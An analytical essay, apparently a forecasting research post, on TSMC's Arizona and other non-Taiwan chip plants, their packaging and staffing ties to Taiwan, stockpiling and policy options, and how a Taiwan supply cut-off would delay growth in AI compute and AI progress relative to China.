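TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made 4 nm chips in large volumes since late 2024. The 4 nm process is a version of the 5 nm generation, so the fab can make processors for many current AI accelerators. TSMC's other Arizona fabs are not producing chips yet.

| Arizona fab | Construction began | Volume production | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2021 | Late 2024 | 4 nm | Producing |
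| Second | 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 | 3 nm | Installing machines |
| Third | 2025 | By the end of the decade | 2 nm and A16 | Machines due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2026 | No date | 2 nm and A16 | Early construction |
| Fifth | December 2026 | No date | Not announced | Groundbreaking |

A16 and A14 are the generations after 2 nm. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) and Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) report the start of work on the third and fourth fabs. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the delivery date for the third fab's machines.

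The second fab shows how much these dates can move. TSMC (2022) expected it to start making 3 nm chips in 2026. The company later postponed this to 2028, then brought it forward as demand for AI chips grew. The latest date is the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Builders finished the structure in 2025, about two years before planned volume production, so a finished building doesn't mean chips will arrive soon. If the third fab goes from its first machines to volume production as quickly as the second is supposed to, it could start in the second half of 2028.

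TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. At the ceremony, President Trump put the company's Arizona investment at $365 billion, according to Corrado, Pardo and Spector's *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC corrected the figure to $265 billion. Most of that money is for plants without a production date. In July, Wei told investors that TSMC had a plan for the latest $100 billion but no firm schedule, because the timing would depend on the market.

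### How much Arizona could make for AI

TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's share of its leading-edge capacity and says only that the site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. It originally planned 20,000 a month for the first fab. That would be about 7% of TSMC's worldwide 3 to 5 nm capacity, if that capacity is roughly 300,000 wafers a month.

Epoch AI estimates that the big AI chip designers used only about 12% of leading-edge production in 2025. The first Arizona fab, with its 7%, could therefore have made more than half of the wafers they used that year if it had made nothing else. AI companies need more wafers now, so the fraction would be smaller.

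But the fab seems to mostly make chips for products other than AI. GeekRadar reports that the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If those chips average 100 square millimetres and a wafer yields 500 good ones, Apple needs 200,000 wafers a year, or about 17,000 a month. The true number is probably lower, because Apple Watch chips are small. Even so, using the fab mainly for AI in a crisis would take capacity away from phones.

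Production in Taiwan is growing too. TSMC plans to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 华尔街见闻. If all the plants were the same size, about 30% of the new capacity would be abroad. One of the Taiwanese plants is another 3 nm fab in Tainan, due to start in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Arizona can therefore expand quickly for years while most of TSMC's capacity stays in Taiwan.

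### Japan, Intel and Samsung

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, started volume production in late 2024, but it makes older kinds of chips for products such as cars and cameras. TSMC now plans to make 3 nm chips at a second Kumamoto fab from 2028. That would give AI companies a source outside Taiwan and the United States, although an invasion of Taiwan could disrupt production in Japan too.

Intel began producing chips with its newest process, 18A, at a new Arizona fab in 2025. It also promised up to $100 billion for a campus in Ohio but in early 2025 postponed the first fab there to 2030 or 2031. Intel's main problem has been finding outside customers. Nvidia has invested $5 billion in the company and agreed to work with it on AI chips, and Apple has been evaluating its factories, Mickle reports.

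Samsung pledged $45 billion for two factories in Taylor, Texas, but had no customer for them until Tesla signed a contract in July 2025. Elon Musk wanted the deal because he worried about an attack on Taiwan, according to three people who spoke to Mickle. Samsung also makes the LPU, an Nvidia chip for running AI models, so foundries other than TSMC can make AI chips. However, Wei said in April that TSMC was working with the customer on the next version of the LPU.

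Companies can't move most chip designs to another foundry quickly. Wei said in July that a customer needs about five years in all to learn a foundry's process, make test chips and wait for capacity. TSMC benefits from this argument as the market leader, but each foundry's process does have its own design rules. A customer that already buys from TSMC can move production to its Arizona plants much faster than to Intel or Samsung, because it can keep most of its design.

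Musk also plans his own chip factory, Terafab. 华尔街见闻 reported in October that TSMC is discussing whether to use some of Terafab's capacity and is considering sites in Texas. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. None of this would provide chips soon, because on Wei's timetable a fab begun in 2027 would reach full production between 2030 and 2032.

### What still ties these plants to Taiwan

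The closest tie is packaging, for which Arizona's AI wafers still go to Taiwan. In a blockade they would pile up in Phoenix.

Some high-bandwidth memory also depends on Taiwan. Each stack sits on a logic chip called a base die, which controls it. TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4, so stacks shipped from South Korea may contain Taiwanese parts. Samsung makes its own base dies, so it would be the safer supplier in a blockade.

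TSMC's Arizona site also relies on Taiwanese engineers. TSMC flew in hundreds to install machines and train staff, and in 2024 about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. A blockade would not remove the people already in Phoenix, and the first fab needs less help from Taiwan the longer it runs. The fabs still being fitted out would suffer more. The Council on Foreign Relations lists labour and water shortages among the limits on expansion. TSMC expects to open a plant in 2028 that will recycle at least 90% of the site's water.

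Most special materials for a fab come from several countries, and shipments from Japan can cross the Pacific without passing Taiwan. Photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern into the lithography machine, could be harder to replace because TSMC makes most of its own in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant could continue making existing chips with the masks it has, but would need a new set for each new design.

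Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first, according to Mickle. Electronics360 reported in 2025 that the government planned tighter controls on exporting advanced processes. TSMC says it introduces new processes in Taiwan first because engineers need to work close to its research centre while they improve them.

This keeps Arizona several years behind Taiwan. TSMC began volume production of 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Arizona. It started 2 nm production in Taiwan in late 2025, while production in Arizona is due to start by the end of the decade. The gap matters more to phone makers than to AI companies, since most accelerators don't use the newest process. From late 2027, Arizona should be able to make processors of the 3 nm generation, which Nvidia adopted in 2026.

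### When an accelerator could be finished without Taiwan

In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By April it had started early construction. In its December announcement, TSMC gave no date for packaging AI chips there.

A packaging plant in Chiayi, Taiwan, began production in June 2026, about two years after construction started, and its production should become stable in 2027, according to *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (2026), also on 华尔街见闻. At the same speed, the Arizona plant would produce its first packages in spring 2028 and reach stable volume in 2029. This rough estimate is optimistic because Arizona's fabs have taken longer than Taiwan's.

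Amkor could be ready at about the same time. It has signed a ten-year agreement to package and test chips for TSMC. When it broke ground on its own Arizona plant in October 2025, it planned to start production in early 2028.

US packaging plants would need to be large to make much difference. If TSMC's first Arizona fab made only AI processors, it could supply 400,000 accelerators a month, assuming 20,000 wafers a month, 40 good dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator. At 16 accelerators per packaging wafer, the United States would need to package 25,000 wafers a month. That is more than a third of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025.

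Intel and Amkor could package small numbers of AI chips outside Taiwan sooner. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, and Amkor packages chips in South Korea. In July, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, welcomed customers' interest in Intel's packaging method, EMIB, because TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting those customers' growth. An accelerator designed for TSMC's method, CoWoS, needs changes before Intel can package it, so customers would have to prepare before a crisis.

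Based on these dates, leading AI accelerators will probably not be finished in volume in the United States before 2028, and a substantial supply is more likely in 2029 or 2030. The accelerators would still need memory from South Korea, which a wider war could cut off.

### Why buyers held back

American companies could have supported these factories earlier. In a secret briefing in July 2023, the heads of the CIA and the US intelligence services warned the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move on Taiwan in 2027. Apple's Tim Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open". But according to Mickle, the companies placed no significant new orders for US-made chips.

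Industry executives told Mickle that chips made in the United States cost over 25% more. That is a serious problem for a phone maker with thin margins, but a small one for an AI chip company. If the dies in a $35,000 accelerator cost $1,000 to make in Taiwan, a 25% premium would add $250, or 0.7% of the selling price. Packaging the chips in the United States would also add some cost, but Nvidia could absorb the total without much trouble.

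TSMC can apparently also afford the cost. It expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, which was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. TrendForce reported that the first Arizona fab earned NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025, its second profitable quarter in a row.

Coordination was probably a bigger obstacle than price. TSMC would not build a fab without orders, and customers didn't want to order chips that were more expensive and a generation older. A single customer usually couldn't fill a new fab. If one company paid more for American-made chips and its rivals did not, it would lose money every year without a conflict over Taiwan.

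Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle that executives think "if we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". That reasoning makes some sense for an executive whom investors judge against competitors, but less for the country, because much of the loss would fall on workers, suppliers and customers who have no say in where Apple or Nvidia buys chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's confidential 2022 report warned its members about those wider losses, but the warning did not change who would pay for an alternative to Taiwan.

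The argument also leaves out the very high prices a company could charge in a blockade if it had the only working supply of finished accelerators. But ordering wafers from Arizona doesn't give a company that advantage until the United States can package chips.

### Grants, tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $50 billion to reduce the cost of American chip production. Its grants lowered the cost of building factories but did little to bring in customers for the chips. TSMC committed more than $50 billion to its second and third Arizona fabs and received a $6.6 billion grant. Intel and Samsung also won grants, but their contracts required them to find customers. When they couldn't, the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion.

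A tax credit may be worth more to chipmakers than the grants. It originally covered 25% of a company's investment, and Congress later raised it to 35%. On a $20 billion fab, 35% is $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. ITIF reports that the credit applies to projects that have begun construction and was due to expire at the end of 2026. That deadline gave TSMC a good reason to break ground in December, regardless of when it planned to start production.

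The Trump administration tried to create demand for American-made chips by threatening tariffs. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told chip executives to buy half of their semiconductors from American plants or pay a 100% tariff. Earlier that year, the threat of tariffs had helped persuade Nvidia to buy more chips from Arizona, which gave TSMC enough orders to announce another $100 billion of investment. The government also took a 10% stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion that the company had been promised under the CHIPS Act, and dropped the financial targets attached to that money.

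Trump's January 2026 tariff was much narrower than threatened. It charged 25% on a small group of advanced chips and exempted those for American data centres, so it did little to change where the largest AI companies bought their accelerators. ITIF estimates that a 25% tariff on all imported chips would reduce US growth by 0.19 percentage points in its first year, while Bloomberg estimates that a yearlong blockade would cost 3.2% of GDP. Even if the broader tariff could prevent that whole loss, the chance of a blockade would have to be about 6% a year (0.19 ÷ 3.2) to justify the first-year cost. The tariff couldn't prevent the whole loss within a year, because new fabs take too long to build.

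Also in January, the United States and Taiwan reached a deal that let Taiwanese chip companies avoid some tariffs if they planned to produce in America. The deal has two parts of $250 billion each, the first of which is direct investment by Taiwanese companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes the second as more investment, but Mickle describes it as credit guarantees. A guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if a borrower can't, so $250 billion of guarantees would not necessarily lead to $250 billion of new factories.

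The Commerce Department credited this deal for TSMC's further $100 billion in July, which it said brought the planned number of fabs and packaging plants to 12. TSMC attributed the decision mainly to demand from American customers. Both probably mattered, because the AI boom gave TSMC a reason to build more factories and political pressure affected how many of them went to Arizona.

### Why 10%, 40% and 50% are different targets

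Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to move to the United States. He also demands that companies buy half of their chips from American plants. Trump expects the United States to have 50% of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. SEMI, the industry's global trade association, forecasts that the United States will make only 10% of the world's chips in 2030, about the same share as in 2020.

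SEMI's forecast covers every kind of chip, and most chips are not leading-edge. Suppose the world makes 100 wafers and the United States makes 10 of them. Five of the 100 are leading-edge, and Taiwan makes 4.5 of those. Moving 40% of Taiwan's leading-edge production to the United States would shift 1.8 wafers, which would raise the US share of all wafers only from 10% to 11.8% but the US share of leading-edge wafers by 36 percentage points.

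SEMI expects American capacity to grow by 50% by 2030, but other countries are also building fabs, so the United States could become much less dependent on Taiwan while its share of world production hardly changed. Conversely, if the government measured a 50% purchasing target by the number of chips instead of their value, a company might meet it by buying cheap American chips and still depend on Taiwan for every accelerator.

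Trump's target looks unachievable under either measure. His term ends in January 2029, about two years after work began on the fifth Arizona fab, and the fastest schedule Wei describes takes three years. Lutnick's 40% has no deadline, but TSMC's plans fall far short of it this decade. Taiwan already has nearly all of the company's leading-edge capacity and is due to get about 70% of its new plants.

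### What a stockpile would cost

Companies could also prepare by storing chips, and many large American companies had several months' supply in 2022. But TSMC doesn't want customers to store its AI chips. Wei said in July that it checks the buildings and racks in customers' data centres to make sure the chips don't end up in inventory. TSMC itself held 87 days of inventory in the second quarter of 2026, but much of that was unfinished wafers in Taiwan, which couldn't be shipped out during a blockade.

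Accelerators are a bad product to stockpile because better ones keep appearing. ITIF uses an estimate that computers and communications equipment lose 22.8% of their value each year. At that rate, if a company kept a constant six-month supply and used the oldest chips first, each accelerator would lose about 12% of its value in storage. Borrowing at 8% a year to buy the chips would cost another 4%. On a $35,000 accelerator, the total is about $5,600, more than 20 times the $250 premium for making its dies in America. AI chips may lose value faster than other equipment because new ones come out so often, though old ones keep their value better when computing capacity is scarce.

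Stockpiling dies for a million accelerators would cost about $1 billion, compared with $35 billion for the finished accelerators. But dies are only useful if there is packaging outside Taiwan and memory to go with them. Making them for storage also takes wafers away from products that customers want now.

A stockpile makes more sense for the simple chips that control a server's power supply. They cost little, and their designs often stay in use for years. A company that stored $100 million of them might pay $8 million a year in interest and lose little value as the chips aged. In a blockade, that reserve could prevent a parts shortage from delaying billions of dollars' worth of servers.

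The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has proposed a tax credit for companies that hold larger inventories of chips. The credit would help with the same problem as American fabs, since a company pays the full cost of its reserve while the rest of the economy gets some of the benefit. A credit worth 10% of the inventory's value each year could cover most of the cost of storing simple chips. Accelerators would need a credit of about 30%, and the government would be paying companies to leave scarce computers unused.

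### A six-month cut-off and a three-year one

A stockpile can supply chips immediately until it runs out. A fab can keep supplying them after that, but it has to be built beforehand. The table compares the two in months of normal supply, assuming that fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan take four years from the start of construction to reach full production, and that they can then provide 20% of normal supply.

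| Preparation | Supply in a 6-month cut-off | Supply in a 3-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month stockpile | 6 months | 6 months |
| Plants already at full production | 1.2 months | 7.2 months |
| Plants one year from full production | 0 | 4.8 months |
| Plants begun on the first day | 0 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the stockpile provides more chips than the plants unless the cut-off lasts longer than 30 months. The plants would produce some chips before reaching full volume, so the last two rows slightly understate their output. Emergency measures could also speed up construction. Machines on order for Taiwan could go to finished buildings in Arizona instead, if their makers agreed and enough engineers were available.

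Switching an existing fab from phone chips to AI chips would not help much in a six-month cut-off either, because the first new accelerators would take about seven months to arrive. Only accelerators already in production outside Taiwan would arrive before the cut-off ended.

A six-month blockade could also cause a 14-month shortage. If it ruined the wafers in Taiwan's fabs, customers might wait another eight months for chips after it ended. A six-month stockpile would cover less than half of the shortage, and plants outside Taiwan that were already at full production could add almost three months of supply.

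## How a loss of chips would change the pace of AI

If no new accelerators arrived for 14 months, the world's stock of AI compute would end up 14 months behind its baseline. AI capabilities would probably fall behind by less, because researchers would keep improving their methods and companies could reassign the chips they already had. The delay would depend mostly on how fast compute was growing before the shock and how fast production recovered.

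### How fast compute is growing

Chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The measure ignores differences in memory and software, and the total includes chips that have since worn out.

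Epoch AI estimates that the flow of new compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. When the flow grows steadily for several years, the stock grows at about the same rate. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At 2.5-fold growth, it would reach about 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, which is consistent with sales figures. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter, equal to another 2 million H100s.

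Much of this growth comes from better chips. Nvidia's unit sales rise only 31%, from 4.5 million in 2025 to an estimated 5.9 million in 2026. A company cut off from Taiwan would therefore lose access to faster chips as well as additional ones.

Data centres would keep growing for a short time after the last chip delivery. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes three to six months. Users might not notice a cut-off until builders had installed the chips already in their warehouses.

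### A temporary cut

The delay from a temporary cut is

delay = T − ln(S₁ ÷ S₀) ÷ ln(g),

where T is the length of the cut in years, S₀ is the stock of compute when it begins, S₁ is the stock when it ends, and g is the yearly growth factor. The second term converts the growth that still happened during the cut into years of normal growth.

Suppose a conflict removes 90% of new chips for one year, starting from a stock of 50 million. The stock would grow by 7.5 million, to 57.5 million, rather than by the baseline 75 million, to 125 million. That 15% growth would normally take 0.15 years (ln 1.15 ÷ ln 2.5), so the stock would end the year 0.85 years, or about ten months, behind the baseline.

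| Length of the cut | Half of new chips lost | 90% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 months' delay | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 4.7 months | 10.2 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 7.1 months | 18.5 months | 24 months |

These figures assume that the stock starts growing 2.5-fold a year again as soon as the cut ends, but from a lower level. This means the chip industry also stops expanding during the cut and then resumes from where it stopped, which is reasonable for a war that halts construction and displaces engineers.

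If a quarantine held back only finished chips, TSMC and its suppliers could keep adding capacity. If production then returned to its baseline immediately after the quarantine, the ten-month delay would shrink to about three months after another year and to about one month a year later. The missing 67.5 million H100 equivalents would matter less as hundreds of millions more arrived. If China also released the chips it had held back, the delay would disappear even sooner.

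Long cuts cause additional delay because chips wear out. If 10% of them failed each year and no replacements arrived for three years, only 73% of the original stock would remain, and the delay would be 3.3 years instead of three. Epoch AI can ignore worn-out chips now because most of the stock was sold recently, but it could not do so several years into a cut-off.

Measuring computing capacity in H100 equivalents may also understate the loss to users. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, largely because newer chips run them better. If 90% of new chips were lost for a year, users would end the year with 46% of the baseline in H100 equivalents but only about 30% of the baseline capacity to run agents.

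### A lasting loss

If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, the yearly supply of chips might fall to a fraction f of its old level and then start growing again from there. If it grew as fast as before, the delay would approach

ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(g).

With a tenth of supply left, the lag would eventually reach 2.3 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.5 years. The stock of chips would fall behind gradually because the installed chips would cushion the loss. It would be 10 months behind after one year, 18 months after two and 24 months after three.

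Every halving of the remaining supply adds about nine months to the eventual delay. The delay is nine months if half of supply survives and 3.3 years if a twentieth survives. Faster growth would shorten it. An older Epoch AI estimate is that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate an industry reduced to a tenth of its supply would make up the difference in only 1.9 years.

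For American buyers in 2026, f is close to zero because even AI wafers made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging. Each year without finished accelerators would add a year to the delay. If US packaging plants opened two years into the cut-off and restored a fifth of the old supply, and supply then grew at its normal rate, the eventual delay would be 3.8 years. Two of those years would come from the wait for the plants, and 1.8 from restarting at a fifth of the old supply.

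Production could easily grow more slowly after a war than before it. If supply falls to a fraction f and then grows by a factor of h each year instead of g, the delay in reaching L times the old yearly supply is

ln(L ÷ f) ÷ ln(h) − ln(L) ÷ ln(g).

| Yearly growth after supply falls to a tenth | Delay in returning to the old yearly supply | Delay in reaching ten times the old supply |
|---|---|---|
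| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 8.8 years |

With slower growth, the delay gets longer every year as the industry falls further behind the baseline. It's hard to say which row is most realistic. An industry with one fab can double fairly easily by opening a second. But part of the earlier growth came from moving to TSMC's newest processes, which are developed in Taiwan. Chip designers would have to get more of their improvements from the processes available in Arizona, Japan or South Korea.

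### Twenty months or fifteen years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI forecasters, cites two very different estimates of the damage to the chip industry. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, from an older discussion, world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

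The pessimistic estimate allows for the loss of TSMC's engineers, who get an unusually high share of working chips from each wafer. A new fab without them might take years to match their results. The estimate also allows for the loss of materials and parts that fabs in other countries buy from Taiwan, and for the years that equipment makers would need to supply so many new fabs at once.

But world chip production could fall to where it was in the early 2000s only if fighting or a shortage of materials stopped fabs in South Korea, Japan and the United States as well as Taiwan. Most of the world's older logic chips and nearly all its memory come from outside Taiwan, and TSMC has been making 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024.

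AI in particular could still be set back by almost a decade, but only if a large loss of chips were combined with slow regrowth, as in the bottom row of the table. The 20-month estimate is more plausible for a company that already has a working process, a customer's design and a place to package the chips. No company outside Taiwan has all three for leading AI accelerators today.

### Better algorithms

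Compute is only one source of AI progress. Researchers also find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the same training would need only a little over a third as many chips a year later.

Training depends on effective compute, the product of the amount of compute and the efficiency of algorithms. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If 90% of new chips disappeared for a year but researchers kept up their pace, effective compute would still grow 3.45-fold (1.15 × 3). The delay would be less than five months, compared with ten months when counting compute alone.

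| Algorithms during a year with 90% of new chips lost | Growth of effective compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Improve at the usual rate, threefold | 3.45-fold | 4.6 months |
| Improve at half the rate, 1.73-fold | 1.99-fold | 7.9 months |
| Stop improving | 1.15-fold | 11.2 months |

Algorithmic progress would also shorten lasting delays. If supply fell permanently to a tenth but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the eventual delay would be about 1.1 years instead of 2.5.

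A loss of chips might slow AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for work other than serving customers or training the models it released. Much of that compute went to experiments. Some ideas look useful in a small model but fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at close to full scale.

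A cut-off in chip supply would stop the number of chips from growing but wouldn't take any away. In the first year, researchers would have as much compute as on the day it began, which is about 2.5 times as much as a year earlier. They made a lot of progress with that smaller amount. Epoch AI expects that companies could continue to research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute. Progress would probably slow gradually, as researchers used up the ideas they could test on existing machines.

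Nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress would slow in a cut-off, since the AI industry has never gone through one, but the falling cost of running models gives some indirect evidence. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips explain some of that fall but not most of it, since Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar improves by only about 30% a year. Abilities that AI already has would therefore keep getting cheaper during a cut-off, even if new ones arrived late.

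### Moving chips between uses

The companies with the best models use less than half of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but they used much of it for cloud customers and for choosing which posts and ads to show.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the compute then in operation. Doubling that share during a cut-off would match six months of growth at their recent pace of about fourfold a year. Quadrupling it, to 60 to 80%, could make up for a year without new chips.

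The two companies could do this only once, and they were already on the way to doing it without a war. Epoch AI calculates that if they continued to grow a third faster than the industry, they would use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. In a cut-off, they would use up that room for growth sooner.

Compute can move from one company to another that values it more. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site. But Google and Meta would be reluctant to give up the chips that run the systems choosing what users see, because advertising depends on those systems and brings in most of their revenue. If chip supplies were cut off, rents would rise, and smaller AI companies, universities and start-ups would lose access first.

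A company can also move chips from serving customers to research. If research already uses 60% of its compute and customers use 40%, moving half of the customers' share increases research compute by a third, equal to about four months of growth at the industry's normal rate. If customers use 60%, moving half of their share equals about seven months of growth. The company would lose revenue, though it would also have fewer new chips to buy.

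### AI that does AI research

Coding agents now do some of AI researchers' work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling about every month. This measures how much work researchers give to agents, not how much faster the research goes.

AI agents could shorten or lengthen the delay caused by a loss of chips. Agents that design better experiments or find faster algorithms would help a company make more progress with its existing chips. But the agents run on those chips too. If they used 1% of a company's compute and their use kept doubling every month, they would need all of it in less than seven months. A company without new chips would soon have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

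If AI can improve AI without much extra compute, the timing of a chip cut-off matters a great deal. Suppose AI could take over most AI research once the stock of chips reached 300 million H100 equivalents. On the baseline, that would happen around the end of 2028. Losing 90% of new chips for one year in 2027 would delay it to the autumn of 2029. The same loss in 2029 would come too late to delay it, and AI systems doing research might already be making up for the missing chips.

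A ten-month delay would also matter more if progress were very fast. Each new ability would still arrive about ten months later, but the gap between what AI could do and what it could have done without the delay would be larger.

### What forecasters leave out

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level usually extrapolate from growth in compute and improvements in algorithms. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that they should also allow for a war whose causes are unrelated to AI. Xi Jinping might act on Taiwan because of nationalism, demography or his own legacy before either government considers advanced AI important. Some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now put their median date for superintelligence in the 2030s, which leaves more years in which a war could come first.

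In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI soon automates AI research. In its original timeline, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States is ahead in compute. In another scenario, mentioned in the LessWrong post, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, when it responds to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. China considers or takes action because of AI in both scenarios, so neither covers a war that begins for other reasons and cuts off the chips before AI is far advanced.

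The post found no mention of a conflict in the overall forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a LessWrong post written during the Iran war, was still asking Kokotajlo's team to revise its compute forecast to account for the loss of Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 report that models a Taiwan shock to measure how exposed the American and Chinese economies are. None of these works combined the probability of such a shock with a date for advanced AI.

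Leaving out the conflict probably makes little difference to a median forecast. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a cut-off that would delay AI by 2.5 years, the average date would move by three months and the median by less. The omission has a larger effect on the estimated chance that AI arrives very late. The LessWrong post acknowledges that the omission matters less for a forecaster who expects superintelligence before 2030 than for one who expects it in 2037.

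### Wartime funding

War might also speed up AI development. Governments paid for radar, jet engines and the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and a US government at war with China could spend far more on AI than companies do now. The LessWrong post predicts "secret Manhattan Projects" if leaders come to see AI as a weapon during the conflict.

Money would have less effect than usual because there would be few new chips to buy. A government could instead take over existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would be about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A project with half of that would have had four times as much compute as OpenAI, a gap equal to about one year of OpenAI's growth. After that, it would have to wait for new fabs to get more chips.

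Secrecy would also slow research, since scientists on such a project could not easily learn from people outside it. Data centres would become targets, and the LessWrong post suggests that American and Chinese sabotage could delay advanced AI considerably. A wartime project could plausibly make up for a brief loss of chip supply for one group of researchers, while AI in the rest of the economy fell further behind.

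### The United States and China after a cut-off

About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. The United States has roughly seven times as much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar figure by adding up chips from different sources.

| Compute available to China | H100 equivalents, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
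| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented chips in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows come to about 1.8 million, close to a tenth of the 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The figures for smuggled and rented chips are the least reliable. ChinaTalk raised its smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of a single case, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly planned to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000.

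A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese official's claim that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). If the official counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, which would fit ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. If he counted 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000.

China would probably lose many of its rented chips in a war. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, but Washington could change those rules in a day. Many of the chips are in Southeast Asia, including at a large site in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle. Losing all its rented chips would cut China's compute by more than a third, while the United States would lose no comparable source of compute.

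After the cut-off, China would have a larger supply of new AI chips than the US. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but more than Nvidia would produce if it received nothing from Taiwan.

Huawei depends on foreign parts too. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up its stock of these parts in 2026. About a million of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese memory, each with roughly half the computing power of an H100. Huawei could therefore produce the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s a year without foreign memory.

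At the end of 2026, the United States would have about 36 million H100 equivalents and China about 5 million, if their shares of the total stay the same. Suppose the United States then gets no new chips, while Huawei doubles its output every year from 500,000 in 2026. Huawei would add 1 million in 2027, 2 million in 2028, and so on up to 16 million in 2031, and China would catch up at the end of those five years. Other Chinese companies make about a fifth of the country's AI compute, so China might catch up slightly sooner, but American production would almost certainly have restarted by then.

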